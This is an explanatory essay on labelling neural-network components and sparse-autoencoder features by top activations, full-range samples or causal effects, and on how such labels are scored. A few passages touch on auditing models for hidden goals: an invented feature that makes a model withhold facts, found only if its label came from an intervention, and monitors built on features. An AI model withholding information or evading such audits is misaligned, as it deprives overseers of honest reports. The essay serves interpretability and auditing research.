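# Labelling model components by their strongest activations, their full range of activations, or their causal effects

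## What a label on a model component is and how it is produced

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the trained systems of numerical units behind modern language and vision models. The numbers inside a network have no names, so researchers often take one part of it at a time, called a component, and write a short description in ordinary language, called a label, such as "curved edges" or "legal disclaimers".

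The labeller can use three kinds of evidence: the inputs that activate the component most strongly, a sample of all the inputs that activate it, weakly or strongly, or how altering the component changes the model's output. These often lead to different labels for the same component.

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of language models, has a page for one component of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The page shows two labels, "instances of the word 'curve' being mentioned", generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "phrases and terms associated with 'curve'", generated by GPT-4o mini. The component is active on 0.008 per cent of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The page also lists the next tokens that the component makes more likely. The top two are "curves" and "curve", and the third, which a reader would not expect from either label,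 is "balls", presumably as in "curveballs".

### From neurons to features

The simplest component is the neuron. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which researchers read as how strongly the neuron responds to the input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 produce an activation of about 0.67. In convolutional networks, which process images, the corresponding unit, which some researchers call a channel, applies a filter across the image and outputs a map of numbers.

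Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, and this makes them harder to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also cites an older example from the vision network Inception v1, where one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. An accurate label for such a neuron would have to be a list, and a labeller who saw only a few of its inputs could easily miss half the entries.

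The leading explanation is superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of shared neurons. Each concept is then a direction in the space of activations, and a space of many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Because the angles are not exact, other concepts look slightly active when one is active. This interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because few are then present together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important concepts when all five were always present, but it represented more than two, with some interference,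 when the concepts were rare.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one explanation for it, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains at length. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Text comes in four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two contexts, because its loss is lower.

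Since neurons are such awkward things to label, many researchers now label something else. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Write x for the list of activations at one point in the model on one token. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

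Here b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f(x) is a non-negative number measuring how much of that direction is present in x. The SAE's encoder computes the f's from x, and its decoder reconstructs x by adding the directions, weighted by their f's, to b. Training penalises both the gap between x and the reconstruction and the total size of the f's. The penalty on size pushes most of the f's to zero on any given token, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. Each direction is a feature, and its f is the feature's activation.

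Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and randomly chosen features were clearly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. The reconstruction was far from perfect, accounting for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. This matters for labels because a feature, unlike a neuron, is part of an approximation of the model. When a feature is inactive on text that its label describes, the label may be wrong, or the feature may have failed to activate where it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that these two cases are hard to distinguish with tests based on labels.

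### The labelling pipeline

Research groups follow roughly the same procedure. They run a large body of text through the model and record the component's activation at every token. They choose some excerpts on which the component was active and ask a person or, nearly always now, a language model to describe what the active tokens have in common. They then score this description, the label, by testing whether a reader who knows only the label can tell where the component is active.

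In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that later work followed. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, took the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly, and had GPT-4 write the label from those (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly.

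In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used method for labelling features. They recorded activations over ten million tokens of web text. To label each feature, they showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They emphasised the active tokens and listed their activation strengths after each excerpt. The excerpts came from across the range of activation strengths, not just the top. A million labels cost about $200.

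Each step of this process limits what the label can contain. In one SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15 per cent of the features never fired on the ten million tokens, so they could not be labelled. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, that share fell to 1 per cent. A labeller shown excerpts of 32 tokens cannot see any pattern that depends on a longer stretch of text. Which part of the component's behaviour the labeller sees also depends on whether the excerpts are the strongest ones or a sample from the full range of activations.

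### Scoring a label

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring, in which a language model reads the label and predicts the component's activation at every token of some test excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Detection is a less demanding task, in which a language model reads the label and a few whole passages, then picks out those in which the component should be active.

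Fuzzing again tests the label on single tokens. The language model sees excerpts with some tokens marked, either the active ones or the wrong ones, and uses the label to judge whether the marks are correct. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative cases, so guessing scores 0.5.

All of these treat a label as something like a classifier, a rule that sorts inputs into those that activate the component and those that do not. A label can fail on recall, the share of activating inputs that it describes, or on precision, the share of inputs it describes that activate the component. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal"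 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, "dog" has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1, and "pet" scores 1 on both. The most common human check, which is to look at a component's strongest inputs and ask whether the label fits them, measures only recall, so "animal" would pass.

These papers use the same terms for different measures. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for how often the context is present when the feature is on, which is the label's recall. They use "sensitivity" for how often the feature is on when the context is present, which is the label's precision, although in statistics "sensitivity" usually means recall. Tian and colleagues measure "sensitivity" without a label. They have a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activate a feature, and count how often the feature fires on them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) treats the feature, rather than the label,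 as the classifier, which swaps precision and recall.

A high simulation score does not guarantee that a label has high precision or recall. Most components are inactive on nearly all text, so a small random sample would usually contain no activations to predict. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored each feature on only 640 tokens, so it mixed random fragments with strongly activating ones. This "top-and-random" mixture became standard. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can miss errors in a label. For example, a neuron that fires only on "2000" might be labelled "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but "2001" will almost never appear in five randomly drawn excerpts, so the label can still get a perfect score. The paper tested 300 of the GPT-2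 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and found an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50.

The newer scores also have problems. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. For simulation scores on a small model, Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent. Detection scores were the most robust to these changes. Fuzzing scores were unreliable under every change, even when the label was only paraphrased.

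*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that, in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the excerpts with correct marks are mostly cropped so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models given the labels reached 0.838. Chen had to rebuild the marks from the pipeline's code, and saw little sign that the language models were exploiting the shortcut. Even so, a score of 0.84 is less meaningful than it looks, because a rule that ignores the label can beat it. The labels do carry some information, since in a simulation test on text without the positional cue, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones.

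### One feature, three labels

In an invented example, a feature fires on 1,000 tokens in a corpus of ten million. The 20 strongest activations all come from spy novels, as do 40 weaker ones. Another 800 come from confidential business text, such as merger memos and non-disclosure agreements, and the remaining 140 are scattered across other text. When a researcher artificially raises the feature's activation while the model answers ordinary questions, the model leaves out facts it would normally give.

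Three people can label the same component differently and each be accurate about what they measured. A labeller who sees the 20 strongest activations writes "spy fiction", which fits all 20 examples but has a recall of 6 per cent over all 1,000 tokens. A labeller who sees a sample from the full range writes "confidential business documents", which has a recall of 80 per cent but fits none of the 20 strongest examples. The researcher who ran the intervention writes "withholds information". This label describes no inputs, so it has no recall or precision in the same sense, and only another intervention could test it.

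Scoring does not settle the matter either, because two tests rank the labels in opposite orders and neither measures the withholding. In a simulation test on five top excerpts and five random ones, "spy fiction" scores very well because all the activity is in the spy novels, where the label predicts it. "Confidential business documents" predicts no activity in any excerpt and scores zero. A detection test in the style of EleutherAI, the open-source research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, might instead use five passages from each tenth of the activation range and twenty in which the component is inactive. About three of the fifty active passages would be spy fiction and about forty would be business text. A perfect scorer would then give "spy fiction" a balanced accuracy of 0.53, barely better than guessing, and the business label 0.90.

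A label based on a component's inputs can leave its function unclear. OpenAI observed that a neuron active on full stops might help capitalize the next word or count sentences, and a label based on its inputs would be the same in either case. One response is to write two labels for each component. *From Input to Output* (2026) does this for features of the model Gemma 2 2B, with one description of the text that activates a feature and another of what the feature promotes in the output.

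The way a label was produced determines what an auditor, somebody who examines a model for hidden goals, can find by searching the labels. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 12 million features that ever fire, and reading one label per second nonstop would take four and a half months. So auditors often search the labels for suspicious words. In the invented model, a search for "withhold" or "conceal" finds the feature only if its label came from the intervention. A search for "confidential" may find the business label, but the auditor would move on because it looks like a harmless topic.

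It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a label that mentions deception as evidence that the model deceives. The label may mean only that the component responds to text about deception, which appears in the training data of any model trained on novels and news. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned against reading too much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

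## The case for labelling by the strongest activations

The labeller who wrote "spy fiction" in the invented example looked only at the strongest activations. This is the field's oldest method, and researchers used it on vision networks for years before they tried it on language models.

### From synthetic images to text excerpts

A researcher who wants strongly activating images can search a dataset for them or make one by activation maximisation. This procedure starts from a random image and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the activation. Left unchecked, it tends to produce high-frequency noise, so researchers add a penalty. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the goal as finding the image x that maximises

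s(x) − λR(x)

Here s(x) is the component's activation, R(x) measures something undesirable, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how heavily R(x) is penalised.

Somebody still has to look at the synthetic image and decide what it shows. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated that step for real images. They assembled a dataset in which people had marked over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent across the dataset. They then compared these regions with those marked for each concept, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The concept with the highest ratio became the unit's label if that ratio was above 0.04.

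This threshold is low. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions each cover 100 pixels, 8 shared pixels are enough. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold and adds that even the best units shown reach a ratio of only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks. This is a good reason to trust their comparisons between networks, but it does little to support any single label. Their human check was also lenient, because raters saw only the 15 images with the strongest activations. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet and 37 per cent in the first. They accepted 91 and 82 per cent of the labels that people had written for those layers.

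Network Dissection can only pick from its list of concepts. MILAN, the method that *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced, produces a free description instead. Its training data came from people who looked at the 15 images that activated each neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and described what they saw. *DeViL* (2023) puts the collection at more than 50,000 descriptions. For a new neuron, MILAN selects the description d with the highest value of

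log p(d | E) − log p(d)

where E is the set of strongly activating regions. The first term rewards descriptions that are likely for those regions, and the second penalises descriptions that would be likely for anything. The result, as *MAMI* (2024) explains, is a label specific to the neuron. Say that "an animal" has a probability of 0.2 given the regions and 0.1 in general, while "a dog's face" has 0.05 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "an animal" scores 0.7 and "a dog's face" 3.9, so the narrower label wins. In practice a weight λ multiplies the second term, according to *CoSy* (2024), and the setting matters. With λ below about 0.3, "an animal" would win.

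CLIP-Dissect labels neurons without needing human descriptions of them. It takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most and uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to choose the word from a long list that best fits them.

OpenAI applied the method to text in 2023, when it labelled GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reran OpenAI's code as a baseline in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. They report that GPT-4 read the five excerpts with the highest activations, out of 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. Atkinson and Feucht give somewhat different figures, but by either account GPT-4 read less than 0.05% of the excerpts, whereas Network Dissection had used 0.5% of image positions.

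Labelling by the strongest activations is still common. Zhou and colleagues list three projects from 2025: PatchSAE and USAE, which explain the SAE features of vision models by retrieving the images that activate them most strongly, and VITAL, which synthesises such images. In 2026 Neuronpedia tags labels such as "instances and mentions of randomness" with the name of OpenAI's format, in which the labelling model receives a list of tokens and their activations.

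### Why look only at the top

One argument for using the strongest activations is that they carry more information about the input. Many neurons are slightly active much of the time, so a slight activation reveals little. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. If a neuron is active at one position in five, its being active carries 2.3 bits. Its exceeding Network Dissection's threshold, which happens at about one position in 200, carries 7.6 bits. If a labeller can read only a few inputs, those that activate the neuron most strongly seem the best choice.

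This argument is weaker for SAE features, which are rarely active. The "curve" component on Neuronpedia is active on 0.008 per cent of tokens, so even its weakest activation carries about 13.6 bits of information. For features, the case for labelling by the strongest activations has to rely on the idea that weak activations are often errors.

Superposition gives a reason to expect such errors. Suppose the directions for two concepts are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1 between them. If the first concept is present with a strength of 20 and the second is absent, a measurement along the second direction still gives 2. An SAE's encoder can subtract a constant to suppress small readings like this, but a reading will remain if the first concept is strong enough. A labeller who samples weak activations may therefore be describing other concepts, a mistake that using only the strongest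 activations mostly avoids.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, make this argument about a feature in a two-layer language model. The feature activates on "black" and predicts the token "board" if "blackboard" has appeared earlier in the text. The researchers wrote a simple rule to detect this pattern and found that it agreed closely with the feature except at the weakest activations, where the feature often fired without the pattern.

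They offer three explanations for the mismatch. One is interference. Another is that their rule was too crude, since some of the apparent errors at medium strength were looser versions of the same pattern and so did fit the label. The third is that the SAE was too small. It had about 16,000 features for a model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a concept without its own feature may show up as a combination of several others. The SAE can't reconstruct the concept without the weak activations this produces, so they aren't noise, but no label on a single feature could describe them, whichever examples the labeller read.

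Defenders can also concede that weak activations mean something but argue that they matter less. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that large activations have more effect on the model's predictions, so interpreting those correctly matters most. The "board" feature fits this view. When Kissane and colleagues removed it wherever it was active in ten million tokens of text, 82 per cent of the resulting increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. A label based on its strongest activations would have described most of what the feature did. But this is one feature with an unusually clear role, and for neurons the top inputs account for only a small part of the total effect.

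A short label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" is easier to search for and test than "the Golden Gate Bridge, similar bridges, tourist attractions and some other monuments". But a label can be short because it leaves something out. For example, the MILAN paper shows a neuron that responds to dogs' faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description omits the cupcakes. OpenAI said that a score of at least 0.8 for one of its own labels meant only that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. It also warned that some neurons may behave in ways too complex for any short description.

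The last argument is that this method requires little text. Five excerpts of 64 tokens come to perhaps 250 words, which a person can read in about a minute, and the reader does not need the activation values. Lee and colleagues replaced OpenAI's long list of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpts and a list of the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, the average simulation score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, which is still poor. The format made no significant difference with GPT-4.

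Cost is a weaker argument for using the strongest activations when a language model reads the examples. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 using Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues describe a version of this pipeline that samples the full range of activations, so labels can be cheap without relying on the strongest ones alone. Human attention is still limited, though, and an auditor checking a label on a feature's page will probably read only the first few examples.

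### How well a top label fits weaker activations

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, Templeton and colleagues measured how well labels hold up as activation falls. They chose four features of Claude 3 Sonnet with simple labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each feature they drew about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data, and Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text fitted the label on this scale:

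| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole context |
| 1 | It relates to the context, but only vaguely or not near the active text |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the active text, or to the context near it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the active text |

When a feature activated strongly, the text fitted its label very well in every case. The fit worsened as activation weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The transit feature's weak activations included mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, and through-holes are at least recognisably similar to tunnels.

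The paper plots these ratings against activation strength. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical commentary, estimates by eye that the Golden Gate label fits fewer than 10 per cent of the feature's activations, and notes that the median activating text is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own rating. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". If an operator monitored a model and shut it down whenever its "code error" feature fired, most of the alarms might be false, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

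A reply under the commentary proposes weighting each activation by its size, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. If a tenth of a feature's activations average 8 and fit the label, while the rest average 0.5 and do not, the label covers 10 per cent of the occasions when the feature is active but 64 per cent of its total activation. Someone deciding whether an alarm is genuine needs the 10 per cent figure, but the 64 per cent figure is better for describing what the feature mostly contributes to the model, if activation size is a fair guide to effect.

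The fall in match shows that a top label can describe only a minority of the cases where a feature is active. The other cases may still be meaningful, because Claude 3 Opus compared them only with the top label. Text about San Francisco's other landmarks gets a low score for "Golden Gate Bridge" whether the feature fired on it by accident or represents something broader, like famous places in the city.

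Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why a label may fit weaker activations less well. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the concepts badly. Directions that are not quite perpendicular may interfere with each other. Or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activation. Ratings against a single label cannot distinguish these causes. A second label written from the weaker examples would help, and comparisons of labels by decile do roughly this.

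They lean towards discounting the weakest activations, and report that setting small ones to zero can improve the match without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. The small increase in error is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the error is a sum of squares. Dropping an activation of 1 adds roughly a hundredth of what dropping an activation of 10 adds, so the total would barely change even if the small activations carried meaning.

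The study has other limits. The researchers picked the four features because they were easy to rate, and the ratings measure only the label's recall. They spot-checked its precision and found that the Golden Gate feature responded strongly to the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages.

In a broader comparison of random features with random neurons, Claude 3 Opus labelled 100 of each and then predicted their activations on new text. The features scored higher on this test and on the 0-to-3 scale. This matters for the choice of examples because the strongest inputs of a polysemantic neuron may all come from one of its meanings, while those of a feature with a single meaning are less likely to leave something out. Even *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which is critical of labelling by the strongest activations, allows that highly activating inputs alone may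 describe SAE features better than they describe ordinary neurons.

### A distribution instead of a maximum

Zhou and colleagues accept that an explanation should concentrate on inputs that activate the component strongly, but they reject using only the single best image or imposing a sharp cut-off. They consider the many distributions q in which the average activation reaches a chosen level m, and choose the one closest to p, the distribution of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log(q(x)/p(x)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

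The solution is a short piece of calculus. Minimising the divergence while holding the average activation at m requires log(q(x)/p(x)) to equal βs(x) plus a constant, for some number β. Hence

q(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and β grows with m. Every natural image keeps some probability, but strongly activating images gain more. In an invented dataset of three images with activations of 2, 4 and 6, setting β to 0.2 gives them weights of 21, 32 and 47 per cent. With β at 1 the weights are 2, 12 and 87 per cent, after rounding. As β increases further, the last image takes everything, so picking the top example from a dataset is an extreme case of the same formula.

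A sharp threshold instead keeps all images above it in their natural proportions and discards the rest. The resulting distribution's divergence from p is log(1/P), where P is the share of images above the threshold, which is the same quantity that measured information in the argument from rarity. A defender of top examples sees this divergence as a benefit because rare responses are informative, while Zhou and colleagues see it as a drawback because the selected images are far from typical ones. For the same average activation, their tilted distribution is never further from p than the truncated one. In a two-dimensional toy problem, at the highest activation level tested, the largest difference in the probability of any event was 0.51 for the tilted distribution and 0.62 for the truncated one.

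They also argue that when a method samples from all images above a threshold, the sampled images tend to sit just over it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. The paper also describes the opposite problem. A labeller who reads only the top four images judges the whole feature from a few extreme cases. In one example, the images generated for a feature at low activation show green courts and line markings, often with no ball, while those generated at high activation all contain a tennis ball. A labeller who saw only the strongest images would write "tennis ball" and miss the court.

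The harshest criticism is of activation maximisation. The image it finds is the peak of a probability distribution, and in high dimensions the peak can be very unlike a typical sample. In a standard normal distribution over 10,000 dimensions, the most probable point is the centre, but almost every sample lies about 100 units away from it. The penalty R(x) also distorts the image, because a penalty on roughness makes it smooth whether or not the component responds to smooth things.

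To apply this principle, Zhou and colleagues steer an image generator with the feature's activation. They tested the method on 100 random features of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, using a variant of the SAE. Four human raters saw four images per feature, without knowing which method had produced them, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. The new method averaged about 2.9, and MACO, a recent form of activation maximisation, about 2. The raters differed widely. One gave the new method 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The study did not include the top images from a real dataset, which most labellers use, so it supports the new method only against other synthetic images.

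A smaller pilot compared neurons with features, using the new method for both. GPT-5.4 rated images for 100 random neurons and 100 random features on the same scale. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features 2.90, and 28 per cent of neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74 per cent of features. Because the method was the same for both, these results don't show that the new method is better than the old one. They agree with Anthropic's finding that features are easier to interpret than neurons.

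Zhou and colleagues keep much of the older practice. They tuned the activation of their generated images to match that of the top four dataset images, so their main comparisons still concern strong responses. They concede that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the model does respond to. The generator's training data also matters. When they used a generator trained only on faces, a standard measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

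## The case for labelling from the full range of activations

If a feature labelled "tennis ball" also responds weakly to empty tennis courts, supporters of full-range labelling count this as an error in the label, because a reader would not expect that response from the label alone. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that a label should approximate the whole function from input to activation, so that a reader can tell which inputs activate the component strongly and which do not. Writing and testing such a label both require examples from the full range of activations.

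They checked 18 scoring measures against this goal. A correct label's score should fall if somebody randomly deletes half of the inputs it fits, and also if somebody adds inputs that do not belong. Only five measures passed both checks, including the correlation between label and activation over all inputs. Recall and the usual mixture of top and random excerpts failed.

Paulo and colleagues ask only that a label predict whether a feature is active, not how strongly. An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so a reader who guessed its average non-zero activation wherever the label fitted, and zero elsewhere, could capture most of the variation. A yes-or-no test counts an activation of 0.5 as much as one of 10, while a correlation gives the 10 far more weight, so anyone who suspects that weak activations are mostly noise has more reason to object to the yes-or-no test.

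### Sampling from every level

The simplest full-range method is stratified sampling, which changes only which excerpts the labeller sees. The researcher takes the excerpts in which a feature fires, ranks them by activation strength, cuts the ranking into ten equal parts and draws the same number of excerpts from each. If the labeller reads 40 excerpts, four come from each tenth.

According to EleutherAI, Bricken and colleagues used 49 excerpts from different parts of the range in 2023. The practice is now common. *DECODE* (2026) takes five excerpts from each quarter of the range, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling across the range as part of a typical pipeline.

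A random draw from all the active excerpts gives nearly the same mix as a stratified one, because each tenth of the ranking contains equally many excerpts. Stratifying mainly prevents the sample from missing part of the range by chance. A random draw of ten excerpts has about a 35 per cent chance of including none from the strongest tenth, compared with 1.5 per cent for a draw of 40.

Paulo and colleagues compared these methods on more than 500 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They tested each label on 100 excerpts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 that did not. Besides fuzzing and detection they used an embedding score, for which a small model converts the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers and ranks the excerpts by their similarity to the label. The score is the probability that an active excerpt ranks above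 an inactive one. The median scores were:

| Excerpts shown to the labeller | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences are small. Stratified sampling raised the fuzzing score by 0.04 over using the strongest excerpts, about as much as showing the labeller 40 excerpts instead of 10. On the embedding score, labels from the strongest excerpts scored highest.

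The two kinds of label made different errors, which the medians obscure. Labels from the strongest excerpts were better at rejecting text that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the active excerpts as activation weakened. Full-range labels also became less accurate on weaker activations, but their accuracy fell less steeply.

This test favours stratified sampling, because its excerpts come from the same mixture of strengths as the excerpts the labeller read. EleutherAI had found a similar advantage in an earlier experiment on GPT-2, and remarked that matching the two sets should raise scores. Paulo and colleagues agree that a test on only the strongest excerpts would not have revealed the effect. So their results show that full-range labels are somewhat better at predicting the full range of activations, but give no reason to prefer those labels if only strong activations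 matter.

The equal split between active and inactive excerpts also makes broad labels look better than they are. Suppose that one label fits 60 per cent of the active passages and 2 per cent of the inactive ones, while a broader label fits 75 and 8 per cent. The broader label has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.84 compared with 0.79. But if the feature is active in one passage in 1,000, then among 100,000 passages the narrower label fits 60 active ones and about 2,000 inactive ones, a precision of 2.9 per cent. The broader label fits 75 active ones and about 8,000 inactive ones, a precision of 0.9 per cent. Both are poor, but an auditor using the broader label to find relevant text would read about three times as many irrelevant passages for each relevant one.

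Sampling also makes the results depend partly on chance. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a different random draw of activating examples, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random lists would. The wording of the labels changed much less than the scores, so the instability seems to come more from the scoring. The researchers recommend running the evaluation on several draws and checking that the scores agree before making any comparisons.

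### Vague labels

The main objection to full-range labels is that they can become too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues give an example of this, and another in which the label written from the strongest excerpts is too narrow. In the second example, a feature responds to the word "buffer", and the narrow label describes something that separates or protects one thing from another. The full-range label adds "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television series. It scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow label.

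For another feature, by contrast, the strongest excerpts produced the better label. That label described food and events where people eat it, often with leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The label from the full range described tokens that often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That could describe almost any English sentence, and the label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than guessing.

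One reply is that this failure is easy to detect. The test showed that the label about prepositions was nearly worthless, so a researcher could discard it. But a label that is too narrow can go unnoticed, because it can get an excellent score if the test uses only the strongest excerpts. A researcher could also write both labels for every feature and keep the one with the higher score. This would probably be affordable based on Paulo and colleagues' figures, although testing a million labels by detection would cost about $6,000, compared with $200 to write them.

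That works for a label as bad as the one about prepositions, but a moderately vague label may still pass. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random text will rarely expose the error, as with "years 2000 and 2001". A better test would include text that nearly fits. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by adding excerpts in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction fires. Its labellers also see up to ten of the strongest excerpts plus five from each quarter of the range, so that the clearest examples are not lost among the weaker ones.

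Another reply is that descriptions should not be judged by a single score. *FADE* (2025) combines four measures, including how the feature responds to examples of the described concept and whether the feature has the expected effect on the model's output. It found that methods relying on a single measure often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions.

The instructions may also be part of the problem. Paulo and colleagues told their labelling model to keep its answer short and not to list possible interpretations. If the excerpts show two unrelated patterns, the model may then look for something they have in common, which in English text can easily be prepositions. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several explanations for a feature, then test and refine them over many rounds. This may help when a feature has several meanings, but it cannot help if the weak activations have no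 pattern or if the feature is easier to describe by its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues measure that effect separately, with intervention scoring.

### A separate label for each band

If strong and weak activations have different meanings, the labeller could describe them separately. This idea comes from vision research and builds on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which replaced Network Dissection's single concept with a short logical formula such as "cat OR dog". The search starts with the concepts that best match a neuron's activations and extends them with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeping the best candidates at each step. Mu and Andreas still matched these formulas only to the top 0.5 per cent of activations.

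La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to all non-zero activations. They first collect a neuron's activations over a dataset in which people have marked the concepts in each image. They then use K-means, a standard algorithm, to sort these values into five bands, from weakest to strongest, so that each value is close to its band's average. They chose this over equal tenths because a fixed cut could split the activations for one concept between two bands. For each band, they find the image regions where the neuron's activation falls within that band, then search for the formula of up to three concepts whose regions overlap most with them.

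The original search took about an hour per neuron, so running it five times would be slow. La Rosa and colleagues therefore first compute an optimistic estimate of each formula's overlap, and measure the real overlap only if the estimate is higher than the best overlap found so far. In a comparison on the strongest activations, this reduced the average number of formulas measured from 39,656 to 129, and the time to less than two minutes.

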